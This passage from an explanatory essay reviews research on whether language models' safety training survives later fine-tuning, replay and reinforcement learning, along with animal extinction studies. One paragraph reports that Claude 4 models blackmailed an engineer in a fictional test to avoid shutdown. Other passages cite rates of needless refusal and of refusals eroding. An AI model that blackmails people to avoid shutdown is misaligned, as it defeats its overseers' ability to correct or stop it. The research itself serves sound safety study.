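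Fine-tuning also removed some excessive caution, a benefit missed by studies that report only harmful answers. Llama refused 72.4% of harmless test requests designed to resemble harmful ones before fine-tuning, and 12.3% afterwards. It lost needless refusals along with sound ones, much as discounting beliefs by elapsed time weakens both outdated and valid ones.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* examines which harmless examples damage safety training. Some change the weights in ways that directly oppose safety training, so a developer might try to leave them out. In one case, using the 100 examples with the least conflict cut the harmful-answer rate from 83.0% to 54.2%, but the rate stayed above 52% in every version tested. General drift in the weights was enough to disrupt the refusals. A possible reason is that the overlap formula for neural networks holds only for one small step, and the overlap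 changes as the weights move.

### Why formulaic refusals are easy to overwrite

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, asked whether the wording of a refusal affects how long it lasts. They started from three models that had not yet had any safety training and taught each one with 9,000 ordinary requests and 1,000 harmful ones. The harmful requests came with one of three kinds of answer:

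- A fixed refusal, picked at random from a short list of stock sentences.
- The answer that an existing instruction-trained version of the model gave.
- A reasoned answer, which explained why the request was harmful and responded accordingly. Zhang and colleagues call their method for producing these NEST.

They then fine-tuned each model on another 10,000 harmless requests. The table shows the harmful-answer rates before and after this step, averaged over three runs. The last column is the share of safe answers afterwards divided by the share before.

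| Model and kind of answer | Before | After | Safe answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B: fixed | 49.3% | 74.8% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B: existing model's | 46.5% | 63.8% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B: reasoned | 28.8% | 58.7% | 58% |
| Mistral-7B: fixed | 23.9% | 86.5% | 18% |
| Mistral-7B: existing model's | 18.3% | 73.2% | 33% |
| Mistral-7B: reasoned | 10.5% | 70.1% | 33% |
| Llama-3-8B: fixed | 41.9% | 79.8% | 35% |
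| Llama-3-8B: existing model's | 37.7% | 68.7% | 50% |
| Llama-3-8B: reasoned | 35.1% | 60.6% | 61% |

Models trained on reasoned answers were the safest at the end in all three cases, but much of their lead came from starting out safer. On Mistral, the rate of unsafe answers rose about as much with reasoned answers (59.6 points) as with fixed refusals (62.6 points). On Qwen, it rose more with reasoned answers. Models trained on reasoned answers still kept a larger share of their safe answers than those trained on fixed refusals in all three cases. Only on Llama was that share clearly larger than with the existing model's answers.

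Zhang and colleagues argue that fixed refusals are weak because they are outliers. An instruction-trained model gives varied answers to ordinary requests, and its most common five-word opening appears in only about 1% of them. For harmful requests, the most common opening appears in more than 20% of answers, and in about half for one Llama model. The model has learned to give almost the same reply to very different requests, in wording unlike its usual writing. Zhang and colleagues argue that this pattern is easy to learn because it hardly depends on the request, and easy to overwrite because little else the model has learned supports it.

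They measure how unusual an answer is by its perplexity under the original model:

perplexity = e^(−average log-probability per token)

After training with fixed refusals, Mistral's answers to harmful requests had a perplexity of 30.0, compared with 2.8 after training with reasoned answers. A perplexity of 30 means that the original model gave the answers a geometric average probability of 1/30 per token.

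Two experiments support the idea. In the first, models learned fixed refusals in roughly 100 steps, about as fast as they learned to answer every harmful request with the same unrelated sentence. In the second, Zhang and colleagues computed the weight changes that each kind of answer required. The changes were large for fixed refusals (58.6 on their scale) and for an arbitrary fixed string (54.4), but small for reasoned answers (7.3). The second experiment used only four requests and one layer of the network.

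Perplexity is at best part of the explanation. Higher perplexity correlated with a larger rise in harmfulness within each of the three settings (0.49 to 0.67), but the correlation across all settings together was only 0.28. On Mistral, the existing model's answers had a perplexity of 7.4 and the reasoned answers 2.8, yet both kept the same share of safe answers. Reasoned answers are also longer, more varied and more closely tied to the request, and the experiments don't separate the effects of these differences.

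A closer comparison used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers. It makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, while limiting how far the model moves from where it started. Zhang and colleagues varied the rule for choosing the better answer to each request from the same pool of safe candidates. When they chose the lowest-perplexity candidates, the harmful-answer rate was 14.8% after DPO and 58.6% after further fine-tuning. When they chose the highest-perplexity candidates, which are less natural, the rates were 12.9% and 65.8%. Training on the less natural answers made the model slightly safer at first, but it lost more of that safety during further fine-tuning.

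Reasoned answers also had the advantage when the later training was on maths. Llama trained on fixed refusals went from refusing 60.6% of harmful requests to 16.2%, while Llama trained on reasoned refusals went from 67.7% to 34.2%, which is still a loss of about half. These models had seen only 1,000 harmful requests in their safety training and were far from safe to begin with, so commercial models with much more thorough safety training may not show the same losses.

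### A case where most of the safety training survived

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, expected a similar loss but didn't find it. The study used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a model acts through simulated tools such as a file manager or a hospital's records. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, the user asks the model to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug without saying how much. The safe response is to ask the user for the dose instead of guessing it and changing the record.

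Plaut took four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Their developers had already trained them for safety, yet they scored only about 1.4 to 1.7 out of 3 for safety on these tasks, because they tended to act at the first opportunity. Plaut therefore trained them with DPO to be safe, then trained them with DPO to be helpful, and measured

persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training alone) / (safety after safety training alone − safety after helpfulness training alone)

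A value of 1 means the second stage did no damage, and 0 means it completely undid the first stage. The average was 0.84, and values for individual models ranged from 0.64 to 1.05.

A persistence of 0.84 is slightly different from keeping 84% of the improvement over the original models. For example, if safety training raised a score by 1 point and helpfulness training alone would have lowered it by 0.2 points, 81% of the 1-point improvement would remain.

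When Plaut reversed the order, training for helpfulness first and safety second, almost none of the helpfulness survived. Its average persistence was 0.11 or 0.04, depending on how tightly DPO held the model to its starting point.

The scoring may explain this difference. Plaut scored every attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness, and trained only on pairs of attempts that differed by at least 2 points on the measure being trained. A model that notices the missing dose and offers the user clear options typically gets 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. In helpfulness training, such an attempt can never be the worse of a pair, because the better one would need a 4. The second stage therefore had no pairs that taught the model to stop asking. Safety training, in contrast, could penalise the most helpful attempts, because a model that completes the task at once but unsafely typically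 gets 3 for helpfulness and 0 or 1 for safety.

Plaut similarly suggests that the safe behavior may already have been close to optimal for helpfulness. The helpfulness training may instead have been ineffective, which Plaut considers unlikely but has not ruled out.

Both stages also used the same 72 training tasks (Plaut tested the models on the other 72), so the models kept encountering situations that called for care. Their caution was therefore not rarely tested in the second stage, and its survival is weak evidence about dispositions that later training never exercises.

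### Why the results differ

The most obvious difference is the kind of safety behavior. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the model had to refuse some requests, and the later training consisted of 10,000 examples in which the right response was to comply. A model can fit those examples by becoming more compliant with all requests. Asking about a missing dose helps with the request, so training for helpfulness is less likely to remove that behavior.

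The training method may matter as well, but mainly in the later stage. Zhang and colleagues also used DPO to teach safety, and a Mistral model then gave harmful answers to only 0.06% of requests. After ordinary fine-tuning on harmless examples, it gave harmful answers to 75.4%, so teaching safety through DPO was not enough to make it last. Plaut used DPO for the second stage too, and unlike ordinary fine-tuning, DPO penalizes the model for moving away from its safety-trained version. Neither study tried both kinds of second stage on the same model.

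Plaut doubts that this penalty explains the result, because the first stage had the same penalty and still changed the models a great deal. Halving the penalty also left average persistence at 0.84.

Other studies of such penalties report conflicting results. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found that penalising changes in a model's output probabilities during fine-tuning barely helped. With the penalty, the harmful-answer rate was 33.5% instead of 36.7% on one model and slightly higher than without it on another. Alssum and colleagues instead penalised changes in the network's internal activity, a method called learning without forgetting, which cut the rate after maths training from 66.0% to 2.7%. The two studies used different models, tasks and penalty strengths, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting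 results.

None of these studies varies a model's size while keeping everything else the same. Plaut's largest model, Phi 4, had persistence scores of 0.76 and 0.78, a little below average. Models of similar size can also differ widely. Over the six task orders, Llama-3-8B's harmful-answer rate rose by almost 28 points, while Gemma-2-9B's rose by about 6, from 2.1% to 8.5%. All of these models are small by current standards, and the results don't show that larger ones would keep their safety training better.

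### Replaying safety examples

The most reliable remedy so far is to include some safety examples in the later training. Alssum and colleagues compared several methods on a model they had first trained for safety with 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests. For methods that use stored examples, they set the number of these at 5% of the size of the new dataset, or 250 for maths or film reviews and 500 for code. The table gives the harmful-answer rate after each task.

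| Method | Stored examples in later training? | Maths | Code | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No | 66.0% | 46.4% | 6.2% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | No | 44.8% | 8.7% | 1.6% |
| MagMax | No | 16.0% | 9.3% | 2.2% |
| Learning without forgetting | No | 2.7% | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| A-GEM | Yes | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Dark experience replay | Yes | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
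| Refresh learning | Yes | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

MagMax runs safety training and later training one after the other, then combines their effects by keeping the larger of the two changes to each weight. A-GEM uses stored examples to check every update instead of training on them directly, and removes any part of the update that would make the model worse at them. Dark experience replay trains the model to keep the output scores it gave on the stored examples before fine-tuning. Refresh learning combines replay with small steps of deliberate unlearning.

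The three methods that used stored examples did best on every task, with little loss of ability in most cases. With dark experience replay, the share of maths problems solved fell from 24.8% to 22.0%. Refresh learning caused a larger loss on film reviews, where accuracy fell from 95.4% to 87.3%.

Replaying very few stored examples may be enough to preserve safety training. In a harder test, where a tenth of the new data was harmful, ordinary fine-tuning on maths led to a harmful-answer rate of 76.7%. Dark experience replay held the rate to 2.3% with 250 stored examples and 3.5% with 50. This is consistent with the case for reserving a small part of memory for rare dangers.

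However, replay can do two things, which Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested separately. They mixed 500 stored requests into the 5,000 examples for each task, 350 of them harmful with refusals and 150 harmless with helpful answers. One version trained the model to give the stored answers. Another trained it to keep the output scores it had before fine-tuning, as dark experience replay does. The table gives averages over three task orders. "Needless refusals" are refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

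| Training | Mistral: harmful answers | Mistral: needless refusals | Llama: harmful answers | Llama: needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Stored answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Earlier output scores | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Replaying the earlier output scores comes closest to simply preserving the models' original behavior, including its faults. Mistral still answered almost half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused most of the harmless ones. Training on the stored answers gave Mistral a new and much stricter policy, so its harmful-answer rate of 1.0% does not measure how well it remembered the old one.

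This also explains why matching output scores worked so much better for Alssum and colleagues. Their model had just been through safety training, so it had good behavior to keep. A developer who replays the outputs of a poorly trained model will preserve its mistakes.

The combined method worked in all six task orders, with harmful answers averaging 7.4% for Mistral and 1.1% for Llama. The models learned their new tasks about as well as without replay, so their scores on those tasks did not show that Mistral had begun to refuse most of the harmless requests in the difficult set. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried using equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples in two of the orders. This cut Mistral's needless refusals by 11 and 15 points but raised its harmful answers by about 6 points and 1 point.

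Both studies stored examples of refusals and then tested whether the model still refused. They don't show whether replaying those examples would also preserve a different disposition, such as asking before taking an irreversible action.

### Filtering the new data

Bach and colleagues looked for a method that needs no safety examples. They measured how much each new training example would change the model's weights and kept the 20% of examples closest to the median. The largest changes come from examples whose answers differ most from the model's usual ones. Many of these examples had very short answers, whereas the model normally writes long ones.

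Researchers fine-tuned three models on four tasks in a row: general instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table gives the average harmful-answer rate across the four stages.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
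| Examples nearest the median | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

Random selection also helped, so part of the benefit may come from training on less data. The rest depends on which examples remain. Bach and colleagues also tried keeping all the examples and limiting the size of each update, but this reduced the rate on Qwen2.5 only to 31.2%.

The rates varied a lot between stages, especially on Llama, where the standard deviation for the filtered version was 17.3 points. Filtering increases computation by 51%. Choosing the examples with the smallest changes made the models even safer, but lowered their scores on the new tasks by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

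Training on short answers can't fully explain lost refusals. In Alssum and colleagues' tests, training on film review classification, which requires the shortest answers, did the least damage. This may be because the model also began to give harmful requests one-word answers, which a judge would count as harmless.

Filtering slows interference but gives the model no new evidence about harmful requests. Even on Qwen2.5, the filtered version answered about one harmful request in ten. Replay did better in the other studies, but it requires the developer to know in advance which dispositions to protect.

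### Later reinforcement learning

The largest AI laboratories now train their models for long periods with reinforcement learning on tasks such as fixing code. A safety disposition might have to last through a lot of this training without being needed.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether improvements in alignment survive reinforcement learning. They trained a smaller Claude model on documents about the company's written principles for its models and, in some versions, then on carefully written conversations. The improvement lasted throughout later reinforcement learning, and alignment continued to improve. But they chose reinforcement learning tasks that rewarded harmlessness, so the model regularly got evidence in favor of its safety dispositions, as in a replay experiment. The test therefore doesn't show what would happen during long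 training on code or maths alone.

Kutasov and colleagues also warn against mistaking a gap in training for forgetting. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that later training had probably not destroyed an earlier disposition against such behavior. Nearly all the safety training had used ordinary conversations and never properly covered how the models should behave when acting through tools.

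In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested persistence under more direct pressure. They trained a model with reinforcement learning in which 5% of the data rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction, then fine-tuned it on bad medical advice. Its scores on three tests unrelated to medicine fell by an average of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.36 for a model without the reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning gave much less protection on the medical tests, which the bad advice affected directly. Scores there fell by 0.26 with it and 0.33 without it.

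The 5% may not have made the difference. The comparison model received none of this reinforcement learning, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of reinforcement learning of any kind might make existing behavior harder to change.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) comes closer to testing a disposition that later training doesn't target. The researchers gave models two arbitrary preferences, one for American options and one concerning cheese, then trained them with reinforcement learning on various tasks. In a control with harmless prompts, the cheese preference remained at 90.0% to 99.7%, while the American preference ended at 18.8% to 89.0%. Ordinary training on code left the American preference at 59.5% if the models had learned it as an assigned rule, and at 77.0% if the rule came with underlying values. The results show that the same later training can preserve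 one learned tendency and erode another, even when it doesn't reward the opposite, although neither preference is a safety disposition.

Dispositions from a model's earliest training can also last. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models whose first training data included favorable descriptions of AI behavior remained better aligned than the others after they all received the same later training, which included 2.15 million conversations. About 150,000 of those conversations were safety examples, so these models did not go long without safety evidence either.

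A behavior whose trigger never appears in later training can survive that training, whether the behavior is harmful or usefully cautious.

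## Whether a lost value is erased or suppressed

When a fine-tuned model answers a harmful request that it used to refuse, the training may have destroyed the refusal or left it in the weights but made something else determine the answer. A value is erased if no usable trace of it remains in the learner, and suppressed if it remains but the learner no longer acts on it. The robot with a 200-day window has erased the ford's value, since its record contains nothing about the ford. An animal's memory and a network's weights are harder to read than the robot's record, so researchers need indirect tests.

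### Three tests for a surviving value

- Faster relearning: the learner regains the value with less training than it needed the first time.
- Return without retraining: the value guides behavior again after a change of place, prompt or time, although the learner has received no new evidence for it.
- Recovery after removal: the value guides behavior again when researchers switch off something that was competing with it.

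Recovering the value with a cue or a removal suggests that something of it has survived, but failing to recover it is weaker evidence of erasure, because a different cue or removal might have worked.

Positive results can also mislead. An agent may relearn quickly because it has become better at learning in general. A robot whose idle estimates drift towards a default of −20 would start avoiding the ford again without remembering any floods. The removal test has a more basic problem, which the two-weight model shows. After training on dry shortcuts, the model's value for the ford is +0.45. Relearning −9.1 means correcting an error of 9.55, compared with 9.1 the first time, so relearning is no faster and the value seems to be gone. But subtracting the 9.55 that later training added to the shortcut weight restores −9.1 exactly. It also lowers the value of a dry shortcut from +5 back to −4.55.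 Undoing all later training will restore any old value, so the test is informative only if most of the new learning survives the removal.

### What extinction leaves behind

The oldest evidence comes from animal learning. Typically, a rat hears a tone before each shock until the tone alone frightens it. Researchers then play the tone without the shock until the fear disappears, a procedure called extinction. *The computational nature of memory modification* explains that the Rescorla-Wagner model, a classic learning theory, treats extinction as unlearning. The model corrects its estimate by a fixed fraction of each prediction error, as a bandit algorithm with a constant step size does. If that fraction were 0.2, 84 tones without a shock would leave less than a hundred-millionth of the original value.

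In animals, by contrast, a fear that has disappeared can return. *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning* (Bouton, 2002) describes an experiment in which animals received eight pairings of a signal with shock, then 84 extinction trials, in which the signal was presented alone, in a different setting. Their fear disappeared after about 20 of these trials but returned when they encountered the signal in the original setting. Other researchers found this effect, called renewal, after more than 160 extinction trials, and 100 trials prevented it no better than 20 did.

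Renewal also occurs with rewards. Crombag and Shaham trained rats for ten sessions to press a lever for heroin and cocaine, then gave them 20 extinction sessions without the drugs. Rats that had gone through extinction in a different setting started pressing again when they returned to the original one, at roughly the rate they had shown when extinction began.

Animals can fear the setting itself, so a good experiment also measures fear without the signal. *Central amygdala micro-circuits mediate fear extinction* reports both measurements for four mice a week after extinction. In the extinction setting, the mice froze 21.4% of the time without the signal and 32.5% with it. In the original setting, they froze 34.8% of the time without it and 73.0% with it. The signal therefore added about 11 percentage points in the extinction setting and 38 in the original one, though four mice are a very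 small sample.

Fear can also return with time alone. In Bouton's laboratory, the response on the first test after a delay could be as strong as at the end of training, though it was usually weaker on the second test. A few shocks without the signal can bring fear back too, mainly when the animal receives them where it is tested. This is less clear evidence of a stored value, because the animal also learns from the shocks that the place is dangerous.

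Bouton proposes that extinction gives the signal a second meaning and leaves the first intact, as with an ambiguous word. The context determines which meaning the animal retrieves, and the second meaning depends more on context than the first. The passage of time also changes the context. Presenting a brief cue from the extinction sessions just before the test reduces the return of fear, which supports this account. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* instead proposes that extinction creates an inhibition that decays with time. Both accounts explain how fear can return without retraining.

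Relearning gives less consistent results. Rabbits relearn an extinguished eye-blink response faster than they first learned it. But after many extinction trials, animals can relearn fear and taste aversions more slowly than they first learned them, even when other tests confirm that the original memory has survived. Slow relearning therefore doesn't prove that the memory was erased. Bouton attributes it to animals still retrieving what they learned during extinction.

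In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) nonetheless make a good case that some procedures erase a value. They taught mice that each of two tones, A and B, brought sugar water half the time. One group then heard only A, always without a reward. The other group also heard A without a reward, but mixed with B trials that were still rewarded half the time. Both groups next had sessions in which neither tone was rewarded, and finally both tones were again rewarded half the time. The first group relearned its response to A within a few trials. The second took about as long as it had to learn the response originally, and seven of its 19 mice never relearned it.

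Jeong and colleagues propose that the mice store how often the tone came before a reward, and use it to calculate

P(reward after tone) = P(tone before reward) × P(reward) / P(tone)

When rewards stop, P(reward) falls to zero, and so does the response. The stored probability, P(tone before reward), stays the same because only a reward can update it. It falls when rewards arrive without tone A.

Bouton's theory suggests another explanation. The second group received rewards while learning that A no longer predicted them, so the return of A's rewards may not have reminded those mice of the original rule. Jeong and colleagues tested a version of this idea with a third group, which first heard tone A alone and received the rewards with B only in later sessions, more than two days after it had stopped responding to A. These mice also relearned A slowly, which makes erasure more plausible. In a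 similar experiment, mice that received extra shocks without the warning tone regained their fear of the tone slowly. If the erasure explanation is right, danger that occurs without its warning sign erases what an animal knows about the sign, but quiet periods do not.

### Avoidance that outlasts the danger

Extinction contradicts the old value on every trial, whereas the robot on the bridge gets no evidence about the ford. Experiments on avoidance are closer to the robot's situation. *Avoidance learning*, a review of the main theories, describes how Solomon and colleagues trained dogs to jump over a barrier when they heard a buzzer that had previously come before shocks. The researchers then sounded the buzzer repeatedly without a shock, which usually reduces fear, but the dogs kept jumping long after the researchers had permanently turned off the shock device.

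This was a problem for the psychologist Mowrer's two-factor theory, in which an animal learns to fear a signal and then acts to relieve the fear. If fear were the only motive, the dogs should have stopped jumping once it faded. The argument assumes that the treatment reduced their fear, as it usually does.

A simpler account is that an animal that successfully avoids shocks never gets the evidence that would lead it to stop. A dog that jumps in time feels no shock whether the device is on or off. *Inhibited Personality Temperaments Translated Through Enhanced Avoidance and Associative Learning Increase Vulnerability* applies this explanation to WKY rats, an anxiety-prone strain that learns to avoid shocks almost perfectly. *Absence of “Warm-Up” during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model* compares them with ordinary laboratory rats in a task where pressing a lever during a warning signal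 prevents a shock. Once the shocks stopped, the ordinary rats soon began to respond later, while the WKY rats kept pressing during the warning for several sessions. A rat that responds late can discover that no shock comes, so an imperfect avoider can correct an outdated value sooner.

But missing evidence can't be the whole explanation. Some WKY rats pressed less by the end of an extinction session, then pressed again on the first trial of the next. They had already experienced warnings without shocks, yet the old response returned, much as fear does after a delay.

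Avoidance also doesn't seem to damage the ability to learn that a danger has gone. *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* reports three experiments comparing rats that had learned to avoid shocks with a yoked group, whose shocks depended on what the avoiding rats did. Over two to four days of extinction, both groups lost their fear of the signal to a similar degree. The robot in the town with the dam may likewise be able to learn that the ford is safe once it has some evidence.

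### Where the analogy with machines fails

The parallel between the dogs and the robot holds because it depends only on what each can observe. The parallel with extinction is much weaker because a table of value estimates keeps only one number per option. After 84 good results at the ford replace the old estimate, it can't be retrieved. The learners that save separate beliefs for each recurring condition are more like Bouton's animals.

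A delay can bring back an animal's extinguished fear, but a stored language model doesn't change while nobody trains it, and a bandit algorithm that discounts observations by elapsed time only loses evidence during a delay.

What animals learn first carries over to new settings better than what they learn later through extinction. The same may be true of language models. Developers add safety training after a model has already learned from a huge body of text, so safety might depend more on context than what the model learned earlier. The gap in tool use that Kutasov and colleagues found fits this idea, but missing training data is a simpler explanation.

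### Spurious forgetting

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, argue that a drop in performance often means a model has lost its alignment with a task rather than the knowledge needed for it. They call this spurious forgetting and found that freezing the model's bottom layers during later training reduced it substantially. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* proposes that task alignment mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, which would explain why a little training can both disrupt and restore that alignment.

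Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, report a particularly clear case of knowledge surviving a collapse in recall. They trained a small language model on facts about two groups of invented people, A and B. The answers for A, such as home towns and employers, came from one list, and those for B from another. They then trained the model only on new people whose answers came from B's list. Recall of the facts about A collapsed, partly returned as this training continued, and then slowly declined. The new training data included nothing about group A, so the recovery had to come from knowledge that had survived.

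The collapse is a case of interference through overlap, as in the robot's network. All the facts use similar wording, so they overlap by similar amounts, and the new answers all come from one list, so the errors push in the same direction. Training therefore shifts the answer scores for all the old facts in a similar way. Suppose the model gives a correct old answer a score of 5, a wrong old answer 2 and one of the new answers 3. If training adds 4 to the score of every new answer, that new answer rises to 7 and ranks first. The correct old answer still scores higher than the wrong one, so subtracting the 4 makes it rank first again.

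The recovery depends on normalisation, a step that rescales each internal state to a fixed size. As the common shift grows, the features that distinguish one person from another make up a smaller share of that state. This helps while those features still lead to wrong answers for the new people. Once the model has learned the right answers, the shift hinders it, and training reverses the shift. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact accumulate and cause the lasting decline. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift from the model's output scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

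When OLMo 2 1B, a language model trained on real text, was fine-tuned on invented people, its recall of old facts dropped and then recovered. With four times as many people, the drop was deeper and lasted longer. With real products and their manufacturers, recall never recovered. The kind of product helps predict its maker, so the common shift remained useful and training never reversed it.

Palit and colleagues then removed the single strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix. This brought back most of the lost facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also reduced recall of the new facts. But once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited model knew more old facts than the unedited model had when it was equally accurate on the new ones, so the edit did more than undo the training.

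These experiments concern facts in small models. Refusals could disappear in a similar way if training on harmless requests made a model more likely to comply with all requests, but the experiments don't test that.

### Hidden safety mechanisms in language models

Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, looked directly for suppressed safe behavior. They studied two reasoning models that DeepSeek had made by training a Llama model with eight billion weights and a Qwen model with seven billion on long worked solutions. The two models gave harmful answers to 33% and 45% of the requests in JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

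Li and colleagues first tried changing only the prompt, then switched off parts of the network. They scored each part by multiplying the size of its weights by the strength of its input. They switched off the parts that scored in the top 40% on reasoning problems, unless those parts also scored in the top 30% on safety examples. Both models became safer, whereas switching off a random 20% made no difference. They conclude that the models' reasoning had masked a safety mechanism that was still present.

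The amount of safety restored is less certain, because the paper calls the result a "clear improvement" in one passage and a "full restoration" in another. The paper also chose the two percentages by how safe the resulting models were on JailbreakBench, and took its safety examples from AdvBench, the other set of test requests. A model that has lost much of its reasoning ability may also give answers too poor to count as harmful, although the random removal partly controls for general damage.

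Li and colleagues note a more serious problem elsewhere in the paper: neither model started from a version with safety training. The experiment therefore shows that the models could behave more safely than they normally did, but not that later training had suppressed an earlier disposition to behave safely.

The repair method SafeReAct provides some evidence about models that did start with safety training. It trains small additions to a few layers for 300 steps. This training moves the model's internal activity on harmful requests towards that of the version without the reasoning parts, which is also given a reminder to be safe. It keeps the activity on ordinary problems close to the original. The table compares SafeReAct with the prompt methods on the two DeepSeek models, using JailbreakBench and a set of school maths problems.

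| Treatment | Llama 8B: harmful answers | Llama 8B: maths solved | Qwen 7B: harmful answers | Qwen 7B: maths solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 88% | 45% | 92% |
| Sample refusals in the prompt | 17% | 77% | 23% | 81% |
| Specially optimised prompt | 19% | 81% | 29% | 87% |
| Written safety reminder | 27% | 75% | 34% | 83% |
| SafeReAct | 0% | 87% | 1% | 91% |

SafeReAct also cut the rate from 43% to 0% on OpenThinker-7B, a reasoning model, and from 47% to 3% on a finance model. Both models had started from safety-trained versions. We would expect such quick repair if the original disposition had survived. To show that it had, the researchers would need to apply the same training to similar models that had never been safe and find that it took longer. Testing with prompts has a similar weakness, since a model may refuse because it is following the new instruction.

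### Cheap repair and missing protection

If a value is only suppressed, a developer may be able to restore it with little training. SafeReAct needed less than a tenth as much training as SafeChain, which trains reasoning models on about 50,000 safety examples, and it harmed the models' maths ability much less.

A suppressed value gives no protection until something restores it. If a robot's habit of slowing down on icy bridges is suppressed, one skid may be enough to restore it, but the robot still suffers that skid. If the skid destroys the robot, suppression is no better than erasure.

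A safety check should therefore test what the agent does in a realistic version of the rare situation, because an agent may fail to act on a value that is still in its weights. If the agent fails the check, tests for suppression help the developer choose between a small correction and full retraining.

A permanent reminder in the prompt could also work, without anyone having to recognise the rare situation in advance. In Li and colleagues' tests, though, such prompts lowered maths scores by 5 to 13 percentage points, and harmful-answer rates were still 17% to 34%.
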